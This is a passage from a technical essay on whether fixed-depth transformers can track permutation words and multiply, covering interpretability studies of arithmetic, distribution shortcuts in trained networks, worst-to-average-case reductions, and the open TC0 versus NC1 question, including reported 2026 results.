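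Counting also doesn't rule out stored fragments. A model that uses parallel composition and merges three shuffles at a time would be right on all 6 × 10^20 sequences with only the 1.7 million triples memorized. So a model can rely on memorized fragments and still have an exact shortcut, if it also has a rule that combines them correctly in every case.

A researcher who controls the training data can test which fragments a model relies on by leaving some out. For example, they could exclude a particular triple of consecutive shuffles. If the trained model fails on long sequences that contain the triple but solves similar sequences without it, it probably looks up triples. A model that merges shuffles in pairs should solve both kinds of sequence.

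### Digit products and a rule for combining them

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a network that multiplies by combining fragments. It has only two layers with four attention heads each, and it multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Its training examples at first included the written calculation. The researchers then removed a few more tokens of the calculation at each stage, until only the problem and the answer remained. A network with the same design scored under 1% when it trained on problems and answers alone, as did one with 12 layers.

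In the first layer of the successful network, each attention head attends to one digit from each number, which lets the network store information about their product at that position. In the second layer, heads collect the products needed for the next digit of the answer. The network prints the ones digit first, and each pass can read the digits already printed, which helps with the carries. The 100 products of two digits are few enough to memorize, and the attention pattern determines how the network combines them.

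The unsuccessful network got stuck in an informative way. It quickly learned the two lowest digits of the product and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the four in the middle. This fits an earlier analysis by Dziri and colleagues, who calculated how much some digits of the problem reveal about a digit of the answer. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about an answer digit Y, and H(Y|X) is what remains once the problem digits X are known, the relative information gain is

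(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. The first digits give a gain of about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. For example, 7,348 × 2,916 must end in 8, because 8 × 6 = 48, and must lie between 14 million and 24 million. A model can therefore get the first and last digits right with simple rules, while the middle digits depend on many digit products.

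Bai and colleagues also found that the network learned to multiply perfectly, without written calculations, when they trained it to predict the running sum for each column in addition to the product. The original failure therefore came from the training, since two layers are enough, at least for four-digit numbers.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The large models people use did not get this special training. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines the internals of four of them: two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Its problems, such as 226 − 68, have two numbers and an answer that fits into one token, so the model has a single forward pass to compute it.

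Activation patching showed that only a few attention heads matter. These heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. In Llama3-8B, the feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for this. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward network, and its output raises or lowers the scores of possible answer tokens.

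Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely token.

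To test whether the patterns matter, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because other types of neurons still contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons of several relevant types at once reduced accuracy far more.

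Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics, and "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The number of possible problems supports the claim about memorization. There are about 500,000 addition problems with results up to 1,000, so 3,200 neurons are far too few for each problem to have its own. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that in three Llama 3 models, neurons mostly follow the same heuristics whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, so they seem to respond to the numbers themselves and not to a memorized string of text.

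Other work has found more order in how models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in addition and subtraction, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by constructing the helix for the sum. These findings are compatible with the narrow neurons, since a neuron that responds to even numbers, for example, could be responding to one coordinate of a larger pattern. But they make it less likely that the rules are unrelated, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their categories by eye.

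### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

Llama3-8B's mistakes give Nikankin and colleagues good reason to deny that it uses an algorithm. A correct method for subtraction works for all numbers, but the model fails on some problems within the range they tested. A lack of relevant heuristics doesn't explain these errors, since on average more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. However, their combined effect in favor of the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. The model adds up many small contributions, and nothing in the mechanism prevents the total from sometimes favoring a wrong answer.

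However, narrow rules can together form a correct algorithm. A model could have 31 neurons that each detect one possible remainder of the result: seven for division by 7, eleven for division by 11 and thirteen for division by 13. Each neuron looks like a crude heuristic, since a remainder of 4 on division by 7 still leaves 143 possible results from 0 to 1,000. But 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, so the three remainders together identify every number in that range. For example, only 158 has remainders 4, 4 and 2. The same idea places long products in TC0. A researcher who examined the neurons one by one could easily mistake this method, which is exact, for a bag of heuristics.

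A set of rules is therefore an exact shortcut for inputs of a given size if the rules cover every case and always combine to give the right answer, however untidy they look. A set that leaves gaps is a shortcut heuristic, even if each rule is mathematically sound. By this standard, Llama3-8B has a heuristic for three-digit arithmetic, though perhaps one close to an exact method.

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) proposes a stricter standard for having found the mechanism behind a task. The rule should be simple and should work far beyond the training data. Wei meets this standard with a 321-parameter network that repeatedly applies one local rule to a grid of digit products. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no mistakes in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 bits. But it needs about n + 2 rounds for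 n bits, so it is not a method for a single forward pass. The standard suits the question of whether a network has learned multiplication in general, but it is too strict for judging answers at one length, where a table of fragments with a complete rule for combining them is just as reliable.

Wrong answers can show which parts of a method are missing. Bolton and colleagues tested small models on about 17,000 multiplication problems with one to four digits per number. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. A decimal digit is determined by its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5, so this model apparently computes the remainder modulo 2 much more reliably than the remainder modulo 5. Its wrong answers were also only 1.1% off on average, which suggests that it separately estimates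 the size of the product fairly well. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which had much lower accuracy, so different models may be missing different parts of the method.

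## Easy and hard distributions of the same task

A partial method fails only on the inputs it doesn't cover, and a test may contain very few of those. The hardness theorems allow for this because they concern the worst case. A task is worst-case hard for constant-depth circuits if every family of such circuits gets at least one input wrong at some length. It is average-case hard under a particular distribution if every such family gets a substantial share of long inputs from that distribution wrong.

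*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on it. The ceiling depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the task. The paper shows this with the word problem for even permutations of five objects, where the task is to find the product of a sequence of shuffles (a word). Suppose that in nearly every test word, at most three shuffles move anything and the rest do nothing. A constant-depth circuit can find these shuffles in order by counting, then look up their product. The ceiling is then close to 100%, even though the word problem is just as hard in the worst case.

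### How resets shorten a long input

Resets have the same effect and are common in real tasks. Suppose each move in the five-cup game has a 1/5 chance of being a reset, which puts the cups back in their starting order, and is otherwise one of the 120 shuffles, chosen at random. The task is still NC1-hard, since a string may contain no resets. But in a random string, only the moves after the last reset matter, and there are four of these on average.

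A model could use only the last 32 moves, which five rounds of parallel composition can combine. It would fail only if none of these moves was a reset, which has a probability of 0.8^32, or about 0.08%. The model would therefore be right on more than 99.9% of strings, whether they had 100 moves or a million. On long strings of random shuffles without resets, it would do no better than guessing.

A constant-depth circuit can even bring the error rate toward zero as the string length n grows, by looking at the last 4·log2 n moves. For strings of 1,024 moves, that is the last 40, and the chance that none of them is a reset is about 0.013%. A lookup table for this many moves has roughly n^28 entries, which is very large but still polynomial in n.

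*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested transformers on about the simplest task of this kind, remembering one bit. In each string of 256 instructions, some write a new bit, some require the network to output the last bit written, and the rest come with a bit that the network should ignore. In the training strings, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and 10% were writes. A rule that looked back only 50 instructions, and guessed if it found no write, would have to guess 0.5% of the time and would give the correct bit 99.7% of the time. With 98% "ignore" instructions and 1% writes, the same rule would have to guess 60% of the time, and its accuracy would drop to 70%.

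The trained transformers looked perfect on new strings like those in training, but made occasional errors on the sparser ones. They also made errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually only a few instructions back, so a short window can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention sometimes spreads over too many positions or focuses on the wrong write. They trained 10,625 transformers, and no change to the architecture or training procedure reliably removed the errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked much better, and 6 of 25 such runs made no error that the test detected. A one-layer recurrent network trained without the extra strings made none in any of 100 runs. Tracking a memory bit needs only constant depth, so the boundary between TC0 and NC1 doesn't explain these failures.

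### Logic puzzles from different generators

A distribution can also make a task easy in ways its designers did not intend. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018, on short logic puzzles. A puzzle might state that Alice is kind and quick, that anyone kind and quick is calm, and that anyone calm is wise, then ask whether Alice is wise. This example takes two steps, and the puzzles in the study took at most six. They also set the weights of a BERT network by hand so that each layer after the first applied one round of rules, and this network solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. BERT therefore had enough layers to solve even the hardest puzzles in the study.

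The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. In the rules-first method, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. In the labels-first method, they decided at random which adjectives were true of Alice, then drew facts and rules that agreed with those choices. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, but with different probabilities. Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles would have worked poorly, since over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps a puzzle takes.

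| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, modified | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

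The last row uses a slightly modified method that produces puzzles with more alternative proofs. The network trained on both original methods did not generalize to these puzzles.

Simple statistics of a puzzle are a good guide to its answer. Adding a rule can only make more conclusions provable, so "true" is more often correct when there are many rules. In the rules-first data, "true" was the answer to about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Combining statistics gives better guesses. The answer was "true" for 90.8% of puzzles with 15 facts, 97.5% of those whose average rule length was also in a certain narrow range, and 99.1% of those that also had exactly 58 rules.

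To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a rules-first data set in which this number no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. The network trained on ordinary rules-first data scored 95.5% on ordinary six-step puzzles but 88.3% on the balanced ones. Training on the balanced data instead raised six-step accuracy on labels-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. The network had evidently relied on the number of rules, but most of the gap between rules-first and labels-first puzzles remained. Balancing many statistics at once soon becomes impractical. For the combination of three above, the researchers would have had to generate at least 55.6 puzzles for every one they kept.

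### Taxi routes and board games

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in networks that had to track a position. They wrote each taxi ride in Manhattan as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The directions don't name the intersections, so a network has to infer where the taxi is to predict a legal turn. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

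All three networks scored well on the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Their top-ranked next direction was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid. Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's direction with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

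| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% per step | 50% per step | 75% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 directions. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of such routes contain at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so almost every detour seems to have made the route invalid. A shortest route passes through an intersection only in ways that make sense for its destination, and the network had apparently not learned what to do in other situations. Random walks cover far more of those situations.

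Even the random-walk network did not have a consistent map. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network that tracks position should allow the same continuations after both routes. The random-walk network did so for only half of the positions tested, and the shortest-route network did so for 10%.

The same contrast appeared in Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on an 8-by-8 board. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both produced only legal games when they chose every move themselves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their own, the network trained on synthetic games still produced legal games 97% of the time, but the one trained on championship games did so only 5% of the time. Neither this result nor the one for taxis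 bears directly on the complexity classes, because Othello games have a limited length and a taxi's position on a regular street grid could be found by counting the moves in each direction.

These studies used small networks trained for a single purpose. Language models have improved a lot since, but their accuracy without reasoning still depends heavily on which problems a test includes. When He and colleagues removed the reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written before its answers, the model still solved about a third of the problems in MATH-500, a common benchmark, but none from AIME, a harder American competition. CodeLlama's failure on most of the new box stories is another example.

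### Scrambling a word without losing its product

Without resets, every shuffle in a permutation word is reversible, so the first move affects the final arrangement as much as the last. One can also turn any word into a uniformly random one and still recover the original word's answer. *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (Miles, 2013) credits this property of group products to a 1988 paper by Kilian.

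Take a word g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and draw n + 1 random shuffles r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. Then replace each gᵢ by rᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ rᵢ, where rᵢ₋₁⁻¹ is the reverse of rᵢ₋₁. In the product of the new word, each rᵢ in the middle meets its own reverse and cancels:

r₀⁻¹ g₁ r₁ · r₁⁻¹ g₂ r₂ · … · rₙ₋₁⁻¹ gₙ rₙ = r₀⁻¹ (g₁ g₂ … gₙ) rₙ.

Putting r₀ in front of this product and rₙ⁻¹ behind it gives the product of the original word.

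For example, let the original word be (1 2), (2 3), which swaps the cups at places 1 and 2, then those at places 2 and 3. Its product is the cycle (1 3 2). With r₀ = (4 5), r₁ = (1 3) and r₂ = (1 5), the first entry becomes (1 2 3)(4 5) and the second becomes (1 2 3 5). The new word's product is (1 3 2 5 4). Applying (4 5) before it and (1 5) after it recovers the original product, (1 3 2).

The new word is uniformly random, whatever the original was. For a fixed r₀ and any target word, exactly one r₁ makes the first entry match the target, then exactly one r₂ makes the second entry match, and so on. Each of the 120^n possible words therefore comes from exactly one choice of r₁ to rₙ, so all are equally likely. Even if the original word was unusually difficult, the new one is no more difficult than an average word. The replacement also adds very little depth, because each new entry depends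 on only three shuffles and a circuit can look up all the entries at once.

### From most words to every word

Suppose that a circuit family of constant depth and polynomial size gives the right product for 60% of uniformly random words at every length. Scrambling turns it into a family that makes no mistakes at all:

1. Scramble the given word k times with independent random shuffles, run a copy of the circuit on each version, and convert each answer back. Every copy is right with probability 60%, even if the original circuit always failed on this particular word.
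2. Take a majority vote. For each of the 120 arrangements, one threshold gate checks whether more than half of the copies chose it. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the right arrangement fails to get a majority with probability at most e^(−0.02k).
3. Use k = 240n copies. The probability of failure on any one word is then below 1/120^n. Since there are 120^n words of length n, the expected number of words on which the vote fails is less than one.
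4. So at least one choice of the random shuffles works for every word. Build that choice into the circuit.

For words of 100 shuffles, this takes 24,000 copies side by side. The circuit's size stays polynomial and its depth constant. The word problem is NC1-complete, so all of NC1 would lie in non-uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which the circuits for different lengths need not come from a single program. The non-uniform version is needed because the argument proves that good shuffles exist for each length but doesn't give an efficient way to find them.

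The same argument works for any accuracy that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. For even permutations, He and colleagues build on *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2012) to prove a far lower limit of essentially 1/60, the accuracy of guessing. They assume that the word problem is hard at all sufficiently large lengths. Under the usual conjecture, the bound holds at infinitely many lengths.

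He and colleagues prove this using the pattern of the errors, because a wrong arrangement may get more votes than the right one when accuracy is low. After scrambling, the errors relative to the right answer have the same 60 probabilities for every word. A circuit can store these probabilities and choose the arrangement that best explains the votes. This fails only if two arrangements explain the votes almost equally well. Because the even permutations of five objects can't be split into simpler levels, that happens only when all 60 probabilities are nearly equal, which means the original circuit performed close to chance. With all 120 permutations, the ceiling is again 1/60, because a constant-depth circuit can compute the parity.

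The form of the question still matters. If a model must decide whether a word returns every cup to its starting place, the answer for a uniformly random word is "no" with probability 119/120, so a model that always answered "no" would score 99.2%. A fair yes/no test could draw half of its words from those that return every cup to its starting place and half from those that produce one particular 5-cycle. Scrambling also works for this version as long as r₀ and rₙ leave the cups in place, because the product then stays the same.

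A similar argument strengthens Ran-Milo and colleagues' result on two chains. Renaming the points at random and listing the arrows in random order turns any instance into a random one with the starting point at the same distance from the end. If the n − 1 possible starting positions are equally likely and a circuit family is wrong on fewer than one in 4(n − 1) instances, then it is wrong on fewer than a quarter of the instances for each starting position, and a vote over renamed copies corrects all the errors. So if NC1 is not inside non-uniform TC0, the error rate must be at least 1/(4(n − 1)) at infinitely many lengths. For chains of ten points, the formula gives 2.8%, whereas assuming only a single failing input gives 2 × 10^−20. The result depends on the distribution, since one lookup is enough if every starting point is one arrow from the end.

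Complexity theorists use this kind of randomization to turn worst-case results into average-case ones. Chen, for example, used an NC1-complete problem that can be randomized this way to strengthen a lower bound for another class of constant-depth circuits.

An easy distribution can explain success on strings with frequent resets, on logic puzzles whose statistics suggest the answer, or on words with few real shuffles. It can't explain a fixed-depth transformer's success on uniformly random permutation words of unlimited length. If the length is limited, the transformer probably succeeds on such words because an exact shortcut fits into its layers. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained small transformers on uniformly random words of even permutations, with the correct product at every position as a training signal. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles,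 respectively.

Accuracy on longer words fell to 1/60, the ceiling, but this is weak evidence for the theorem. On a solvable group with 60 elements, for which the ceiling is 100%, the networks' accuracy on words of 128 elements was only 1/4, so they had not learned the constant-depth solution. The drop for the five-object permutations could also be a failure of training.

### Changing the distribution to test the explanation

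If a model succeeds because its test inputs are easy, its accuracy should fall on a harder distribution, with the task and input length unchanged. Which distribution to test depends on what might have made the original inputs easy.

| Change | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|
| Make resets rare or remove them | The model uses only the most recent moves |
| Replace "do nothing" moves with real shuffles | The model can combine only a few shuffles |
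| Scramble each permutation word | The original words had helpful regularities, or the model had memorized them |
| Use highly ordered words, such as one swap repeated 100 times | The method works for typical random words but not for all words |
| Generate the same kind of puzzle in another way | The model uses statistics specific to the first generator |
| Balance the answers for each value of a simple statistic | The model uses that statistic |
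| Insert random legal moves | The model can handle only the states that ordinary sequences reach |
| Compare two sequences that lead to the same state | The model does not reliably recognize that the state is the same |

Scrambling is especially useful for puzzles from books or websites, because it preserves the length and the tester can still work out the original answer. But it also turns simple swaps into arbitrary permutations, and a model may fail because it has rarely seen such moves. To check for this, the tester can first measure the model's accuracy on one or two arbitrary permutations.

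A fall in accuracy after the input distribution changes is not evidence that the task needs more than constant depth. Networks trained on parity or on remembering one bit failed after such changes, although both tasks are in TC0. A useful control is to give the new inputs to a recurrent network, or to the same model with reasoning tokens. If accuracy stays high there but falls in the single forward pass, confusing or badly worded inputs don't explain the fall, and the original score probably depended on the distribution.

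## The unproven separation of TC0 and NC1

The hardness of random permutation words and the original argument about transformers both depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were equal, a constant-depth method for tracking five cups would exist, and a transformer could in principle have learned it.

By early December 2026 no one had proved or refuted the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ, although major results in complexity theory were appearing almost weekly. A proof would make premise 3 of the impossibility argument a theorem. If the classes were shown to be equal, the argument would fail for the five-object word problem and everything else in NC1. It would still hold for harder tasks, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, as long as TC0 doesn't contain all of P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

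### Where the proofs stop

There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits and far fewer small circuits, so nearly every function needs a circuit of exponential size. Proving this for a particular function is difficult. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (October 2026) gives about 3.1n two-input gates as the best lower bound for a specific function when the depth is unlimited, and mentions a preprint that raises it to 3.5n.

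Theorists know much more about AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. In the 1980s, several of them proved that constant-depth circuits of these gates need exponential size to compute parity. The proof fixes most of the input bits at random. If 45% of the bits become 0, 45% become 1 and 10% stay free, an AND gate that reads 20 bits almost certainly outputs 0, because the chance that none of its bits becomes 0 is about 6 in a million. The gates that remain undecided depend on so few free bits that the circuit can be rewritten with one fewer layer. After a few repetitions, the circuit's output is constant, even though flipping any remaining free bit would still change the parity.

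A majority gate's output usually still depends on its free bits after this random fixing. If the gate has 1,000 input bits and 900 are fixed, about 450 of them are 0 and 450 are 1. The two counts typically differ by about 30, so the 100 free bits still determine the output.

Another method approximates each gate by a low-degree polynomial, and it also covers gates that count modulo a prime. The table shows what theorists have proved for constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits. NQP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in slightly more than polynomial time, and NEXP contains those whose solutions it can check in exponential time.

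| Gates | What the circuits provably cannot compute |
|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT (AC0) | Parity |
| The same, plus counting modulo one prime | Majority |
| The same, plus counting modulo any fixed number (ACC0) | Some problem in NQP |
| The same, plus majority (TC0) | Nothing known, even in NEXP |

The last two rows are from *Push the ACC0 lower-bound frontier below NQP*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems that its editors last checked in August 2026. They show how far researchers are from separating TC0 and NC1. The five-cup problem is in P, a much smaller class contained in NEXP, so a proof that no constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size solve it would also answer the open question about NEXP.

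*Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations*, by Grewal and Kumar, describes the largest part of TC0 for which anyone has such bounds. Its circuits may contain gates that check whether more than k inputs are 1, but only for k up to roughly n^(1/(2d)), where n is the number of inputs and d is the depth. For a million inputs and depth 3, that limit is about ten. Current proofs therefore don't cover a majority gate on all million inputs, which has to check whether more than half a million are 1.

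Even two-layer circuits are poorly understood if their threshold gates can give their inputs arbitrary weights. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that one very hard function needs about n^2.5 gates, the first progress on this question in nearly a decade. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves that another needs nearly n³ wires, the connections between gates. Both bounds are polynomial, so neither shows that a function is outside TC0. For comparison, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof turns a single transformer layer into a circuit of depth 9 or more.

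### The natural-proofs barrier

Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes a link between proving that problems are hard and detecting patterns in random-looking data. Razborov and Rudich used this link in the 1990s to explain why the methods that work for AC0 fail for TC0.

They noticed that most known proofs rely on a property of functions with three features:

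- Functions with small circuits of the given kind never have the property.
- A large share of random functions have it.
- A computer can quickly check for it in the function's full table of outputs.

For AC0, the property is roughly that the function does not become trivial when one fixes most of its inputs at random. Razborov and Rudich called proofs of this type natural. Any property used in such a proof also distinguishes the truth tables of functions with small circuits from random truth tables.

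Cryptographers try to construct functions that defeat every detector of this kind. Naor and Reingold designed functions that TC0 circuits can compute. If certain cryptographic problems are hard, these functions look random to any efficient test, and no natural proof can show that a function lies outside TC0. *TC0 wires*, another entry in the catalogue, concludes that a proof that a function lies outside TC0 would need to use a property that is rare among random functions or hard to check.

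The barrier depends on the security of these functions, and it leaves room for other methods. Ryan Williams of MIT found one that starts with an algorithm for satisfiability, the question of whether some input makes a given circuit output 1. Suppose the algorithm is slightly faster than trying all inputs. If every problem in NEXP had small circuits of the kind it handles, a computer could guess a small circuit that encodes a long solution and check it without writing the solution out. The computer would then solve some problems faster than a proven limit allows, so some problem in NEXP must not have such circuits.

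Williams obtained the first bound for ACC0 this way. According to *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, no one has a suitable algorithm for threshold circuits of arbitrary polynomial size, even at depth 3. With such an algorithm, theorists could begin to place problems in NQP outside TC0, but separating NC1 from TC0 would need further ideas because NC1 is a much smaller class than NQP.

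### How a slightly better bound would be enough

Allender and Koucký found in 2010 that a modest lower bound would separate TC0 from NC1. They used the problem of evaluating Boolean formulas, which is NC1-complete, but the idea is easier to see with shuffles.

Suppose some circuit of constant depth d multiplies n shuffles using n³ wires. Multiplying a million shuffles directly would take 10^18 wires. Instead, one can cut the sequence into 100,000 blocks of ten shuffles and use a small copy of the circuit for each block. Each copy has 1,000 wires, for a total of 100 million. This leaves 100,000 products, and five more such rounds reduce them to one. The whole circuit has depth 6d and about 110 million wires, close to n^1.33.

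Smaller blocks and more rounds bring the exponent closer to 1. With m rounds it is about 1 + 2/m, and the depth is still constant because m doesn't depend on n. So if the problem has TC0 circuits, it also has constant-depth circuits with fewer than n^(1+ε) wires, for every positive ε. Proving that n^1.01 wires are too few at every constant depth would therefore show that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Chen and Tell lowered the requirement further in 2019 by letting the blocks grow from round to round. In the example, only 100,000 products remain after the first round, so 100 million wires are enough to multiply them in blocks of 31. The third round can use blocks of 170, which leaves 19 products for the fourth and last round. With growing blocks, the part of the exponent above 1 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. After 20 rounds it is about 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for equal blocks.

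To rule out all such circuits, a proof must therefore show that a circuit of depth D needs n^(1 + c^−D) wires, for every c above 1 and all sufficiently large D. It must cover every c because the construction's c depends on the depth and size of the original circuit. For example, c is about 1.04 for an original circuit with depth 10 and n³ wires.

A bound of this form has existed since 1997, when Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved it for parity with c ≈ 2.41. The remaining gap in c is numerically small but greatly changes the bound, and *TC0 wires* describes it as a cliff between a routine calculation and a major separation. At depth 10 with n = 1 million inputs, ignoring constant factors, the bound requires 0.2% more than n wires when c = 2.41 and about 11,000 times n when c = 1.04. Parity can't close the gap, because it is in TC0 and has circuits almost as small as the bound allows. According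 to *TC0 wires*, no better value of c was known for any NC1-complete problem as of August 2026.

### What 2026 settled

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that one solution shows that randomness does not help computers whose memory grows only as the logarithm of the input length (L = BPL). *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) lists results missing from the release, including P ≠ NP and a proof that some NEXP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Several other 2026 results that might seem relevant to TC0 and NC1 leave open whether the two classes differ.

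In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, by showing that the permanent of a matrix (the determinant's formula without the minus signs) needs algebraic circuits of more than polynomial size. The Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains why this doesn't carry over to ordinary circuits. Algebraic circuits only add and multiply, and may be much weaker than circuits that can work on individual bits. Even the corresponding result for circuits on bits would only show that some counting problems need more than depth (log n)². TC0 and NC1 both lie below that depth, so they could still be equal.

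**3SUM and shortest paths.** 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm solves it in substantially fewer than n² steps, and that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network takes about n³. An Anthropic model found algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. These results concern total work, whereas TC0 and NC1 differ in circuit depth. 3SUM was already in TC0, because a circuit can check all triples at once.

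The **exponential time hypothesis** was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three yes/no variables. At the end of October, OpenAI refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose exponent, n·log log n/√log n, grows slightly more slowly than n.

The new satisfiability algorithm doesn't give Williams's method the speedup it needs for large threshold circuits, because translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. If the circuit has n inputs and n² gates, running the algorithm on the translation takes longer than trying all 2^n inputs.

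The result closest to this question concerns element distinctness, the problem of checking whether all the entries in a list are different. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the result in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the lower bound as n(log n)^a two-input gates for some positive a. It is the first lower bound for a problem of this kind that grows faster than n. Infobae quotes Williams as calling the method a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation. In the same report, Zamir says the chance of someone ever settling P versus NP may have risen from 1% to 5%.

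Shallow circuits can solve element distinctness by comparing all pairs of entries at once, so a bound for it can't separate TC0 from any larger class. The bound is also too small for Allender and Koucký's argument, since n(log n)^a eventually falls below n^(1+ε) for any positive ε.

Extending the same kind of bound to the five-cup problem would not help, because the new bound holds at any depth. Circuits of unlimited depth can solve that problem with a number of gates proportional to n by applying the shuffles one after another, so a proof that constant-depth circuits need n^(1+ε) wires must rely on their limited depth.

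### Relying on a conjecture after 2026

In November, William Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, listed four of his favourite hardness conjectures. That year's results had refuted three of them and proved the fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture. His favourites are not a random sample, but the outcome is reason enough to give less weight to expert consensus on a conjecture.

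Experts also disagreed more than the literature suggested. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Williams says he had publicly doubted the exponential time hypothesis and felt vindicated.

Gasarch had earlier drafted a comparison of the reasons for believing such conjectures. Many people have tried and failed to refute each of them. For P ≠ NP, he finds another reason more convincing, which is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He regretted that no comparable theorem supported the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths or the exponential time hypothesis.

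By that standard, TC0 ≠ NC1 is in a better position than the three refuted conjectures. By Barrington's theorem, a constant-depth method for five cups would give one for every problem in NC1. TC0 ≠ NC1 is also a less precise claim. Lowering an exponent from 2 to 1.9992 was enough to refute the 3SUM conjecture, but refuting TC0 ≠ NC1 would require a method whose depth doesn't grow with the input at all. Still, a single such method would refute it, and AI models proved very good at finding algorithms in 2026. If they keep failing to find this one, that will be modest evidence for the conjecture.

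A refutation might also change little in practice. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, before counting overhead. A constant-depth method for five cups could likewise need a million layers, in which case no existing transformer could be using it. After the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, Fortnow pointed out that its consequences may still be true. Similarly, the statement that transformers of realistic size can't track five cups at every length follows from TC0 ≠ NC1, but it could be true even if the two classes are equal.

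### Could a transformer's success be evidence?

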